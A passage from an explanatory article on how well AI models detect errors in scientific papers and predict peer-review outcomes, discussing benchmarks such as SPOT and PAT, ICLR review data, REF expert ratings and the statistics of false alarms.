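The result depended heavily on which model judged whether a reported error matched the known one. Zhang and Abernethy used o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as graders and required both to agree. o3's score would have been 80.4% with Gemini as the only grader, but 50.2% with o3 as the only grader. In one case, a model had flagged an equation without a number, the author had withdrawn the paper over equation 13, and Gemini rated these as "extremely likely" to be the same equation.

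A withdrawal also requires an author to notice the error and admit it. About half of the test papers are in mathematics, where a broken proof is hard to defend. Papers with weak experiments may be less likely to be in the collection, because their authors can keep defending them.

Removing errors in code and raw data was fair to the models, but the editor's submissions will contain such errors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit in which Luo and colleagues used work by two AI research systems, some of which had hidden methodological failures. Auditors who saw only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing on a balanced set of cases. Those who also had the files from the research process were right 81.5% of the time. Asking authors for code and data might therefore help more than using a better model.

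A model may also have read about a paper's withdrawal during training, which would contaminate the test. This may be less common than one would expect. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed articles that journals had retracted. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models said the article had not been retracted. A model with web search could look up the notice, so Zhang and Abernethy gave their models no search tool.

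### Errors confirmed after publication

SPOT, a benchmark that Son and colleagues released in 2025, contains 91 errors in 83 papers. According to Xi and colleagues, the errors came from withdrawn papers in WithdrarXiv and from comments on PubPeer, a website where anyone can criticise a published paper anonymously, and human annotators then established what each error was. Annotation gives more reliable labels than an author's one-line comment, but it is slow, so the benchmark is small. It also contains only errors that somebody reported. Many are duplicated images, which a careful reader can spot without knowing the field.

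Google used part of SPOT to test its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which runs several Gemini agents on one paper. The first agent divides the paper into segments, such as proofs and experiments, and assigns more computation to the difficult ones. Other agents each check one segment, with the full paper as context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch invented papers or theorems.

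In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain why they did not just run a plain model many times. If each run lists ten problems and has a 10% chance of including the critical one, the reader must check about 100 problems from ten runs to find one that matters.

SPOT includes 29 equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science. PAT found 26 of them (89.7%), and a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%). In one paper, the plain model accepted a false claim about Banach spaces, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. The difference in detection rates is large, but with only 29 errors, PAT's long-run rate on similar errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 96%.

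The best model in the original SPOT study scored 21.1%, but some of the improvement since then comes from more lenient grading. The original grader required the same keywords as the reference answer, while Google's accepted any logically equivalent description, and one of the authors checked its decisions. The test also measured only sensitivity, so a tool that listed 50 problems in every paper could have scored just as well.

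Google offered authors reviews from PAT before they submitted papers to ICML and STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Authors are good judges of the errors it reports because they know their own proofs. Among survey respondents, 11.6% at STOC and 35.4% at ICML said PAT had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. One author had missed a bug for months and had to change or add seven or eight pages.

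But only 55.8% of STOC respondents and 64.8% of ICML respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. An author can dismiss a wrong complaint in minutes, whereas an editor who doesn't know the subject might reject the paper because of it.

The survey figures need some caution. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report 869 responses for about 4,500 papers, and authors who liked the tool may have been more willing to reply. They also report that 73.3% found the feedback very or mostly helpful, while the Google paper gives 90.7% for ICML.

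| Test | Errors | Model and date | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, inserted errors after filtering | 713 | GPT-5, 2025 | 39.1% |
| Litvak, psychology papers | 100 | GPT-5.5, June 2026 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics, long prompt | 177 | GPT-5.5, 2026 | 61.3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning, long prompt | 180 | GPT-5.5, 2026 | 81.1% |
| Zhang and Abernethy, withdrawn papers | 245 | o3, mid-2025 | 48.2% |
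| Jayaram and colleagues, SPOT proof errors | 29 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | 55.2% |
| Jayaram and colleagues, SPOT proof errors | 29 | PAT, 2026 | 89.7% |

The difficulty of the errors and the strictness of the grading vary so much that the table can't rank the models. GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in one field and 81% in another with identical instructions. An editor would do better to test models by inserting errors into a few dozen sound papers from the journal's own field. This is cheap to run, since GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about 30 cents per paper.

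### Why three flags in four can be wrong

The editor also needs to know the model's specificity, the share of papers without a serious flaw that the model does not flag, because sensitivity doesn't measure how it handles sound papers.

Suppose 100 of the editor's 1,000 submissions have a serious flaw, and the model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%. It flags 60 of the 100 flawed papers. It also flags 20% of the 900 sound papers, or 180. Only 60 of its 240 flags, or one in four, are correct.

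The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are nine times as many sound papers as flawed ones. The next table shows the effect of changing one of the assumptions.

| Flawed papers in 1,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 80% | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| 100 | 90% | 80% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 100 | 60% | 95% | 60 | 45 | 57% |
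| 300 | 60% | 80% | 180 | 140 | 56% |

Raising sensitivity from 60% to 90%, which is close to PAT's score on SPOT, increases the share of flagged papers that contain errors only from a quarter to a third. Raising specificity from 80% to 95% more than doubles that share, yet most published tests concentrate on sensitivity.

Flags are still useful for deciding which papers to check first, because a flagged paper is two and a half times as likely to be flawed as a randomly chosen submission. But an editor who rejected every flagged paper would turn away 180 sound ones and still miss 40 flawed ones among the 760 unflagged papers.

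### When a false alarm is a real error

Specificity is hard to measure because measuring it requires papers known to be sound. Testers usually substitute published papers, or the original versions of papers before errors were inserted. When the model flags one of these, the tester records a false alarm, but the model may have found an error that everyone else missed. If 60 of the editor's 180 false alarms turned out to be real errors, half of the flags would be right instead of a quarter.

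Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their systems on the original papers, without inserted errors. Skepthical, an agent system they built, raised 106 flags on the 15 astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. A panel of models, helped by software that redid some of the calculations, judged only three of the flags clearly false and the rest confirmed or at least arguable. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, the panel rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

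Zubeldia and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of flags that are wrong. Elsewhere the term often means the share of sound papers that get flagged, which is 100% minus the specificity. If a model raises one trivial but correct complaint about every paper, the first rate is 0% and the second is 100%, and an editor who rejected every flagged paper would reject everything.

Thelwall's models reported errors in most of the ordinary articles he tested. After the retraction test, he gave them the full text of about 34,000 such articles from eight journals published by MDPI. He asked whether each contained "clear errors" in its methods and told the models not to mention anything they were unsure about. Gemma 3 27B answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal, GPT OSS 120B for 58% to 95%, and DeepSeek R1 70B for 58% to 86%. Thelwall looked at claims about 30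 articles. Some were wrong, and some were correct but minor, such as a missing decimal point. He found two plausible cases, both too complex for him to be sure about.

These are smaller open models, but a stronger one may not be more selective. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published machine learning papers, and the model flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. Asking a model whether a paper has any error is therefore nearly useless for an editor. The model has to judge whether the error is serious enough to change a conclusion.

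### Have experts check the flags

The remedy is to have experts decide whether each flag is right. Bianchi and colleagues did this for 60 papers in which their checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake. They examined all 316 flags and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They were assessing their own system, so an outside team might have confirmed fewer.

Most of the 263 confirmed mistakes were minor. The people who checked them considered 86 potentially substantive, and the AI checker had marked 62 of those 86 the same way. In a separate test, the AI checker found 60% of 90 inserted mistakes. An editor could therefore trust most of the individual errors it reported, but couldn't assume that a paper was sound because it had found nothing serious.

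In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. A scientist from the relevant subfield decided whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

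The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human referee on each paper, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60.0% were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of the best-rated referee's. Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms arose because the models did not know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material in long papers and supplements, or exaggerated small problems. Comparing the AI reviewers' scores with the referees' scores would not have revealed these differences or weaknesses.

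The scientists spent 469 hours on the ratings, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. They rated about 36 criticisms of each paper, so the time needed to read it was spread over many ratings. The editor would need longer per complaint, because each of the 240 flagged papers has perhaps one serious complaint. Checking a random sample of 50 flags would be enough to estimate roughly how many are right.

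Even an answer key written by experts can mark a correct answer wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics from specialists who had already worked out the answers. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any of the models in the benchmarks above, got 98% right. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two of the problems did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was defensible. Chandra and colleagues used a key that allows for the conventions the agents chose. If the key had accepted only one convention for each problem, an agent that chose a different one both times could have scored at most 96%, and the missing 4% would have looked like the agent's mistakes.

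Rechecking an answer key only where an agent disagrees with it misses any error that the agent and the experts share. The editor has the same problem if experts examine only the flagged papers. In the example, 40 of the 760 unflagged papers, or about 5%, are flawed, and the editor will learn about them only if experts also read some of the unflagged papers. In a random sample of 100, experts would find about five flawed papers, provided that they catch what the model missed.

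## Compare AI scores with acceptance and publication decisions

Tests with known errors only help with soundness, because nobody can insert a known amount of significance into a paper. Editorial decisions depend on both qualities, and journals and conferences have made many thousands of them. If a model's scores predict which papers editors accept, the scores must reflect something editors reward or something correlated with it. But the decisions are not ground truth. The NeurIPS experiments showed that a second committee would often have decided differently, and it is not clear from an acceptance which quality earned it.

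### Finance papers and three top journals

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o score 276 papers from the 2024 meeting of the American Finance Association and six 2024 meetings of the National Bureau of Economic Research, using the versions that the conferences had posted. The model's training data ended on 1 October 2023, three months before the first meeting and four weeks before any of the papers appeared in a journal. Two years after their meetings, 18 papers (6.5%) had appeared in one of three top journals, the *Review of Financial Studies*, the *Journal of Finance* or the *Journal of Financial Economics*.

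A logistic regression estimated how the chance of publication changes with a paper's score. It adjusted for the authors' school, publication record and editorial experience because GPT-4o could see their names. It also adjusted for the paper's length, number of authors and conference. A paper whose overall score was one standard deviation higher had a 44% higher chance of publication, or about 9.4% instead of 6.5%.

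The next table shows the factor by which the odds multiply when a score rises by one standard deviation. A factor of 1 means no relationship. The 95% intervals in brackets were calculated from the published coefficients and their standard errors.

| Score | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1.64 (1.09–2.46) | 2.24 (0.97–5.19) |
| Correctness | 2.00 (1.01–3.93) | 1.97 (1.11–3.50) |
| Exposition | 1.95 (1.20–3.17) | 1.63 (0.93–2.86) |
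| Originality | 0.93 (0.62–1.41) | 0.86 (0.56–1.34) |
| Significance | 0.87 (0.53–1.42) | 1.48 (0.83–2.62) |

GPT-4o's correctness and exposition scores predicted publication, but its originality and significance scores did not. Correctness or exposition alone predicted publication better than the overall score, which combines all four. Lu and colleagues conclude that LLMs can check whether research is correct, but not whether it is important.

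They tried to improve the significance scores by giving GPT-4o a well-known guide for referees, which explains that most submissions are correct and that importance often decides whether they are accepted. The significance scores still did not predict publication. The correctness scores still did, but the exposition scores no longer did, so the exposition result depends on the prompt.

In a second sample, of 41 accounting papers, the overall and correctness scores again predicted publication, but the significance score did not. This sample adds little evidence because top accounting journals had published only five of the papers and the regression estimated eight coefficients.

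GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning effort, showed a similar pattern on the finance papers. It gave every paper a lower correctness score than GPT-4o did, by 1.74 points on average. This does not affect the regression, which depends only on how the papers' scores compare with one another.

Lu and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's scores reflected memorised outcomes instead of the papers' content. In a new session, they gave it each paper's title and authors and asked for the publication status. It answered that it did not know for 90% of the papers. It labelled 10.4% of the unpublished papers as published, but only 7.4% of the published ones, so these labels look like guesses. Adjusting for them barely changed the relationship between score and publication. GPT-5's training data ended later, in September 2024, and it correctly named the journals of four papers. Lu and colleagues removed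 two of these from the analysis for both models because those papers had been submitted or were online before that cutoff.

### What 18 publications can show

With only 18 published papers, the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 44% increase runs from about 4% to 85%.

The scores were also tightly bunched, with a standard deviation of only 0.36 points out of 10 for GPT-4o's correctness score. The model gave whole numbers, and Lu and colleagues averaged four runs, so the averages moved in steps of a quarter of a point. A difference of one standard deviation therefore means that one or two of the four runs gave the paper an extra point. An editor who ran the model once would often miss that difference.

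The conclusion that models can judge correctness but not significance requires the two coefficients to differ from each other. Two nearly equal estimates can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance, so it is not enough that one passes and the other fails. The published figures allow a rough test of the difference. On the regression's logarithmic scale, GPT-4o's coefficients are 0.691 for correctness (standard error 0.35) and −0.141 for significance (standard error 0.25), a difference of 0.83. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of this difference is √(0.35² + 0.25²), or about 0.43. The difference is then 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. For GPT-5, it is only 0.7 standard errors from zero.

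So the contrast is suggestive for GPT-4o but not established for GPT-5. Significance scores may still carry information, since GPT-5's interval includes more than a doubling of the odds of publication for a one-standard-deviation increase in significance score.

Even if the contrast is real, it has explanations other than a model's inability to judge significance:

- The conferences had already selected these papers. If the selection committees favoured important questions, the papers differed less in significance than a journal's submissions do, and any judge's significance scores would predict less. The NIH reviewers who had to rank only good applications faced the same difficulty.
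- A two-year window favours papers that were nearly finished. Journals had published only 27 of the 276 papers by its end, and many finance papers take more than five years to be accepted. Authors make a draft more convincing and clearer as they revise it, but they usually choose the question at the start. A model that could only tell how finished a draft was would therefore give correctness and exposition scores that predicted quick publication.
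- Referees and editors may themselves be poor at recognising significance. A model with better judgement than theirs would then get no credit for it.

The claim that models can check whether research is correct also goes beyond the evidence, because a paper published in a top journal may still be wrong. Lu and colleagues asked whether the analysis was "scientifically convincing", but GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.41 with its exposition scores, so they may partly measure clear writing. Tests with known errors are better evidence of whether models can judge correctness. The finance study does show that a three-sentence prompt can extract some information about what editors will accept, though the margin of error is wide.

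### Human and AI reviews at ICLR

ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so researchers can compare human and AI scores on far more papers. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one. Suppose a model gives three accepted papers 8, 7 and 5, and three rejected papers 6, 4 and 3. It scores the accepted paper higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except the 5 and the 6, so its AUC is 8/9, or 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

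Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analysed 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. A Pangram Labs detector had classed 15,899 of them (21%) as fully AI-written. Reviewers had submitted these as their own, so they show how some reviewers used chatbots and are not a designed test of AI judges. Baumann and colleagues averaged each paper's human and AI scores separately and compared both with the final decisions.

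| Papers included | Number | AUC, human scores | AUC, AI scores | AUC, all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one review of each kind | 8,015 | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| At least two reviews of each kind | 1,850 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

The human scores predicted decisions better, but part of the gap in the first row comes from the number of reviews. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, so a typical paper in that row had more human reviews than AI ones. This makes the human average less noisy. Requiring two reviews of each kind cuts the gap from 0.112 to 0.047.

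The human scores also helped determine the decisions they predict, because area chairs read them before making a recommendation. A low score makes rejection more likely, and the rejection then counts as a successful prediction in the AUC. Area chairs also received the AI-written reviews but may have given them less weight. ICLR ran two detectors on all reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated, so that they could consider this when looking for low-quality reviews. If area chairs discounted the flagged reviews, the AI scores would predict decisions less well than the human scores even if they were just as accurate.

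This circularity also affects the 0.884 for all scores combined. The area chairs saw every review, so an average that leaves some out will usually predict their decisions less well. The figure does not show that AI reviews added anything true about the papers. The gap between human and AI scores, which Lu and colleagues cite in support of their conclusion, is weaker evidence than it appears.

During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a security flaw to reveal the identities of authors and reviewers, and some reviewers came under pressure to change their scores. ICLR reset all scores to what they were before the authors replied. It also assigned new area chairs, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. Bichler and Gopal therefore leave 2026 out of their comparisons over time.

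A test can even give the model the referees' judgements directly. In *FirstPass*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a paper at *Nature Communications* went through two rounds of review or more than two. It was right for 80.5% of papers, while always guessing two rounds would have been right for 65.4%. But the model read the referees' reports and the authors' replies as well as the paper, and the journal eventually published every paper in the data. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model would judge a new submission.

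An editor can avoid the circularity by hiding the model's scores from everyone who decides on the submissions. A fair comparison with human reviewers would also need a reviewer whose score the decision-makers never saw.

### When AI reviews are part of the reference

The AI-written reviews also make it harder to test a new model against the ICLR archive. In the data of Baumann and colleagues, 8,108 of 14,174 papers (57%) had at least one review classed as fully AI-written. The remaining reviews include some that people wrote with AI help. A model whose scores match the average review score may therefore be partly matching other models' scores.

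The detector's labels seem fairly accurate. Baumann and colleagues found 58 reviews that authors had publicly accused of being AI-written, and the detector had independently classed 50 of them as fully AI-written. But removing the reviews with that label would still leave the AI-assisted ones. Using reviews from before ChatGPT would avoid the problem, but models have probably seen many of them in training.

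If AI wrote some of the reviews used as the reference, a model's measured agreement with that reference would probably be higher, because models agree with one another more than people do. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR papers. The two models' scores correlated at 0.49, while the scores of two human reviewers of the same papers correlated at 0.14.

The AI reviews were also more alike in their text than the human reviews. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then measured the similarity between lists, with 1 as the maximum. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 when models wrote them and 0.81 when people did. Reviews of different papers averaged 0.65 for GPT-5.1, 0.55 for Claude and 0.47 for people. Some of the similarity comes from stock questions. The phrase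 "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrase in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. The difference was much smaller among the reviews that people had submitted to ICLR, where fully AI-written reviews of different papers averaged 0.486 and the rest averaged 0.467.

For an editor, this means a second model is less independent than a second referee. If one model overlooks the storage problem in the pancreatic cancer paper, another may well overlook it too. But two perfect judges would also give identical scores, so the correlation of 0.49 doesn't show whether the models agree because they judge papers well or because they share the same biases.

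Baumann and colleagues also note that AI and human scores correlated only weakly, at 0.15. Two human reviewers of the same papers agreed no better. Individually, GPT-5.1's scores correlated with a human reviewer's at 0.26 and Claude's at 0.12. Because the human reviewers agreed so little with each other, and there were only 60 papers, the comparison does not show that the models judged worse than people.

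### Models that read only the paper

Other researchers have had models score papers after the decisions were made, so the scores could not affect the outcomes. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models on about 25,000 ICLR submissions and their outcomes. They removed the authors' names and any formatting that would reveal an acceptance, and tested the models on sets in which half the papers had been accepted. Their best model, which reads images of the pages, predicted 68.3% of decisions correctly, with an AUC of 0.736. Among general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 65.6%, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest AUC, at 0.711.

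PaperScorer's 68.3% accuracy is about as good as one committee's accuracy in predicting another's decisions. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, committee 2 accepted 22 of the 43 papers that committee 1 accepted (51%) and rejected 101 of the 123 that it rejected (82%). On a test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, those rates would give an accuracy of about 67%. The comparison is rough because ICLR is a different conference, PaperScorer often read papers that had been revised in response to reviewers, and a committee that knew half the papers had been accepted would have been more lenient. Konan and colleagues estimate from the 2021 experiment that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 80%.

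It is less clear what PaperScorer has learned. A simple formula based on countable features, such as paper length and the number of references to figures, reached 61.1%. When Konan and colleagues shrank ten pages into a single image, a model trained on such images still reached 66.1%, although the underlying model could read only about 30% of the text, down from about 80%. They suspect that the model relies partly on a paper's overall look. Careful authors may produce both good research and good figures, so appearance can predict acceptance without being a reason for it.

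The general-purpose models were often better at ranking papers than at deciding which to accept. An agent running GPT-5.5 accepted 10% of the papers, while GPT-5.5 without the agent accepted 74% when it read page images, yet their AUCs were similar (0.667 and 0.692). An editor would therefore do better to use such a model's ranking and set the acceptance cutoff separately.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) reports a higher AUC of 0.82 on 300 ICLR 2026 papers for AIPR, a reviewing tool that Georgantas developed. On 100 of these papers, AIPR with a stronger model reached 0.87 and a one-paragraph prompt to the same model reached 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance. But AIPR's scores varied much less between runs, by 0.7 points compared with 2.8 for the prompt.

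These high figures may be partly due to the choice of papers. A third of the accepted papers in the sample were orals, which are papers selected for a talk, but orals made up only about 4% of the papers ICLR accepted that year. Orals tend to have the highest human ratings, so including more of them makes accepted papers easier to tell from rejected ones. AUCs from different samples therefore can't be compared directly.

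Novelty and applicability carry 70% of the weight in AIPR's overall score, which is some evidence against the idea that models can judge only correctness and clarity. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model that rates a paper's methods highly may give it a higher novelty score as a result.

The tool was most useful at the bottom of the ranking. ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest fifth, compared with half of the whole sample. If the editor's 1,000 submissions resembled ICLR's, with an acceptance rate of 27.4%, the same cutoff would pick out about 270 papers, of which the conference would have accepted about 11. That could help the editor decide which papers to read first, but the result shows agreement with ICLR's rejections, some of which were probably mistakes.

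Predictions are much less useful for papers with middling reviewer ratings, where an editor would most want help. All the models that Konan and colleagues tested performed close to chance on these papers. At ICLR's actual acceptance rate, PaperScorer was right in 82% of its predictions of rejection but only 47% of its predictions of acceptance.

Models and reviewers disagree about which accepted papers are best. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR 2026 papers on similar topics. A third were orals, a third posters (the ordinary form of acceptance) and a third rejected. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none rated orals significantly higher than posters. The human reviewers did, with median ratings of 6.5 for orals and 5.33 for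 posters.

The human ratings again had an advantage, because they helped to decide which papers became orals. The choice of the best papers is also especially unreliable. In 2021, the two NeurIPS committees chose lists that barely overlapped. A model may fail to predict such a choice because it is bad at recognising outstanding work, or because the paper contains little that would let anyone predict it.

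## Compare AI scores with expert ratings

Expert ratings are more informative than acceptance decisions because they show how good the experts thought a paper was. The United Kingdom's Research Excellence Framework (REF) has collected such ratings in every academic field. In its 2021 round, at least two experts scored each of 185,594 research outputs, mostly journal articles, from one to four stars. The results guided the allocation of about £2 billion of funding a year, so the experts had good reason to take care. They considered originality, significance and rigour but gave one overall score, so even a model that matched their scores perfectly might not judge soundness and significance equally well.

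### Why departmental averages lower the correlation

The REF destroyed the scores of individual articles and published only how many of each department's outputs received each star rating. Thelwall therefore gives every article the submitting department's average score, then correlates a model's scores with those averages.

Even a perfect judge would get a low correlation this way. Suppose one department submits articles that deserve 4, 4, 3 and 3 stars, and another submits articles that deserve 4, 3, 3 and 2. Each article counts as its department's average, which is 3.5 for the first department and 3 for the second. A judge that gave all eight articles the stars they deserve would correlate with these averages at only 0.38, because most of the variation is within departments. As with the ceiling for reviewers, the highest possible correlation is the square root of a share of variance, here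 the share between departments.

In clinical medicine this share is only about 5%. For *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT*, Thelwall, Jiang and Bath (2025) had GPT-4o mini score 9,872 articles five times each. Its average scores correlated with the departmental averages at 0.134, which is 59% of the theoretical maximum of 0.226. The larger GPT-4o reached 0.153, or 68% of the maximum. The paper gives 35% for GPT-4o mini because it squares both correlations before dividing them.

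The 59% would also estimate the model's correlation with the destroyed article scores, but only if the model's errors were unrelated to an article's department. The articles came from 31 departments, with an average of about 318 each, so unrelated errors would nearly cancel out in a department's average score. The model's departmental averages should then have correlated with the REF's at more than 0.9, but the correlation was 0.395. The model therefore seems to make similar errors on articles from the same department, perhaps because departments specialise. Thelwall and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT is poor at assessing work in prestigious medical journals, work that directly affects human health, or both.

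The choice of departments can even reverse the sign of the correlation. In *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, Thelwall (2024) sampled up to 200 articles per field from the highest- and lowest-scoring departments and found a correlation of −0.12 in clinical medicine. Thelwall later traced this to the unusual specialities of the departments in that small sample.

### Departments are easier to rank than papers

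*In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026) extended the test to 107,212 articles in all 34 REF fields. GPT-4o's scores correlated positively with the departmental averages in 33 fields. They did better than citation rates in 26 fields when the citations were recent, and in 21 when they had had longer to build up. Physics was the clearest exception. However, citations are an undemanding standard. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2023) found that their correlation with research quality ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across fields.

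The newer GPT-5 mini did even better. When Thelwall compared whole departments, the model's scores correlated with REF scores more strongly than citations did in 31 of the 34 fields, and the highest correlation was 0.905.

A model can reach a correlation that high for departments even if it is mediocre at judging single articles. Suppose article quality has a variance of 1, of which 0.05 lies between departments, as in clinical medicine, and the model's score is an article's quality plus a random error with a variance of 3. The scores then correlate with the quality of single articles at 1/√(1 + 3), or 0.5. Averaging over a department's 300 articles reduces the error variance to 3/300, or 0.01, so the correlation for departments is about √(0.05/(0.05 + 0.01)), or 0.91.

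If the scores follow a bell curve, this model ranks two departments correctly about 87% of the time, but two articles only 67% of the time. The editor has to choose between individual articles, so the errors can't cancel out as they could over a set of 300 papers.

### Quality or the authors' description of it

ChatGPT was given only titles and abstracts in these studies, so it could not check methods or tables. *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025), an earlier version of the 107,212-article study, concludes that the model is only guessing at quality from the abstract. In earlier tests, ChatGPT's scores matched expert scores better without the full text than with it. *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) reports the same result for some peer review data, and infers that the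 model relies on what authors report about their own work.

The abstract of the pancreatic cancer paper would probably not mention how the two hospitals stored their blood samples. A model given only the abstract could rate the result as important if true, but would have little chance of detecting that the study is unsound.

Some of the model's scores may also reflect style. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) found that the average sentence length of 500 clinical medicine abstracts correlated at 0.306 with ChatGPT's scores but at only 0.150 with expert scores. The expert scores were Thelwall's own estimates of what each article would have received in the REF. Even if better research tends to come with longer sentences, that would not explain why the correlation is twice as strong for ChatGPT. Kousha and Thelwall did not rewrite any abstracts,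 so their results do not establish that long sentences cause high scores.

Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT draws on information about institutions from its training data, but it seems unlikely to be looking up departmental results directly. Those results are public and could have been in the training data. To use them, though, ChatGPT would have to use one spreadsheet to link an article to its department and another source to link the department to its results. Thelwall gave the model no authors or affiliations, and none of the ChatGPT reports he read mentioned any. Kousha and Thelwall also cite tests in which ChatGPT could rarely identify an article's department or even its journal.

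A paper's topic can still hint at the strength of its department. If the strongest departments work on genetics and the model scores genetics papers highly, its scores will follow the departmental averages even if it can't tell good genetics from bad. In one field, GPT-4o's correlation was higher than a perfect judge of articles would have achieved. Thelwall suggests the model may sometimes be better at assessing departments than articles.

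A small test with private quality scores avoids much of this problem. ChatGPT scored 51 articles by a single author 30 times each, and Thelwall reports that its average scores correlated with the private scores at 0.66. ChatGPT could not have looked up the private scores, and differences between departments could not explain much of the correlation. But the private scores came from within the research team, and another expert might have ranked the articles differently.

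Novelty is especially hard to judge from the authors' account, because authors present their work as new. In *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models only the novelty claims from the introductions of 1,684 conference papers and compared the models' assessments with the reviewers' comments. They concluded that the models have a limited understanding of scientific novelty. However, the reviewers had the whole paper, so the test cannot separate poor understanding from missing information.

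### Scientists rate hypotheses about their own work

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from people who knew the subject. They selected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and invited their authors to take part. For each preprint, a model extracted the scientific puzzle and its background, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses, and each author was sent five to rate from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. After removing careless responses, Bao and colleagues had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

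Three AI judges then rated the same hypotheses with the same instructions. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35 on any quality. The best judge was a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that could search the web. The judges came closest to the scientists on how likely a hypothesis was to be true. This resembles the finance study, in which correctness scores predicted publication and significance scores did not. But probability is not the same as soundness, because a hypothesis can be probable before anyone has tested it.

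The AI judges rated almost everything as fairly good, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Telling the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

It is hard to say how bad a correlation of 0.35 is, because Bao and colleagues did not measure how closely two scientists would agree about the same hypothesis. If the ratings were as reliable as those of a single NIH reviewer across the full range of applications, the highest correlation a judge could be expected to reach would be 0.58, and the best judge's 0.35 would be about 60% of that.

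Unreliable ratings are only part of the explanation, because the ratings also contained a pattern that general-purpose judges missed. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on some of the ratings and tested it on pairs of hypotheses it had not seen. In biology, 69% of the time it picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated as more novel. General-purpose judges that compared two hypotheses directly agreed with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, and their choices changed when the question was reworded.

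That pattern may partly reflect the scientists' taste. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more probable and feasible but less novel. More highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses, even when the ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability were the same. Training an AI judge on such ratings makes it agree more with scientists, but does not necessarily make it better at choosing ideas that succeed.

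The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and human ones 6.20. The gap was larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave averages of 6.67 and 4.36.

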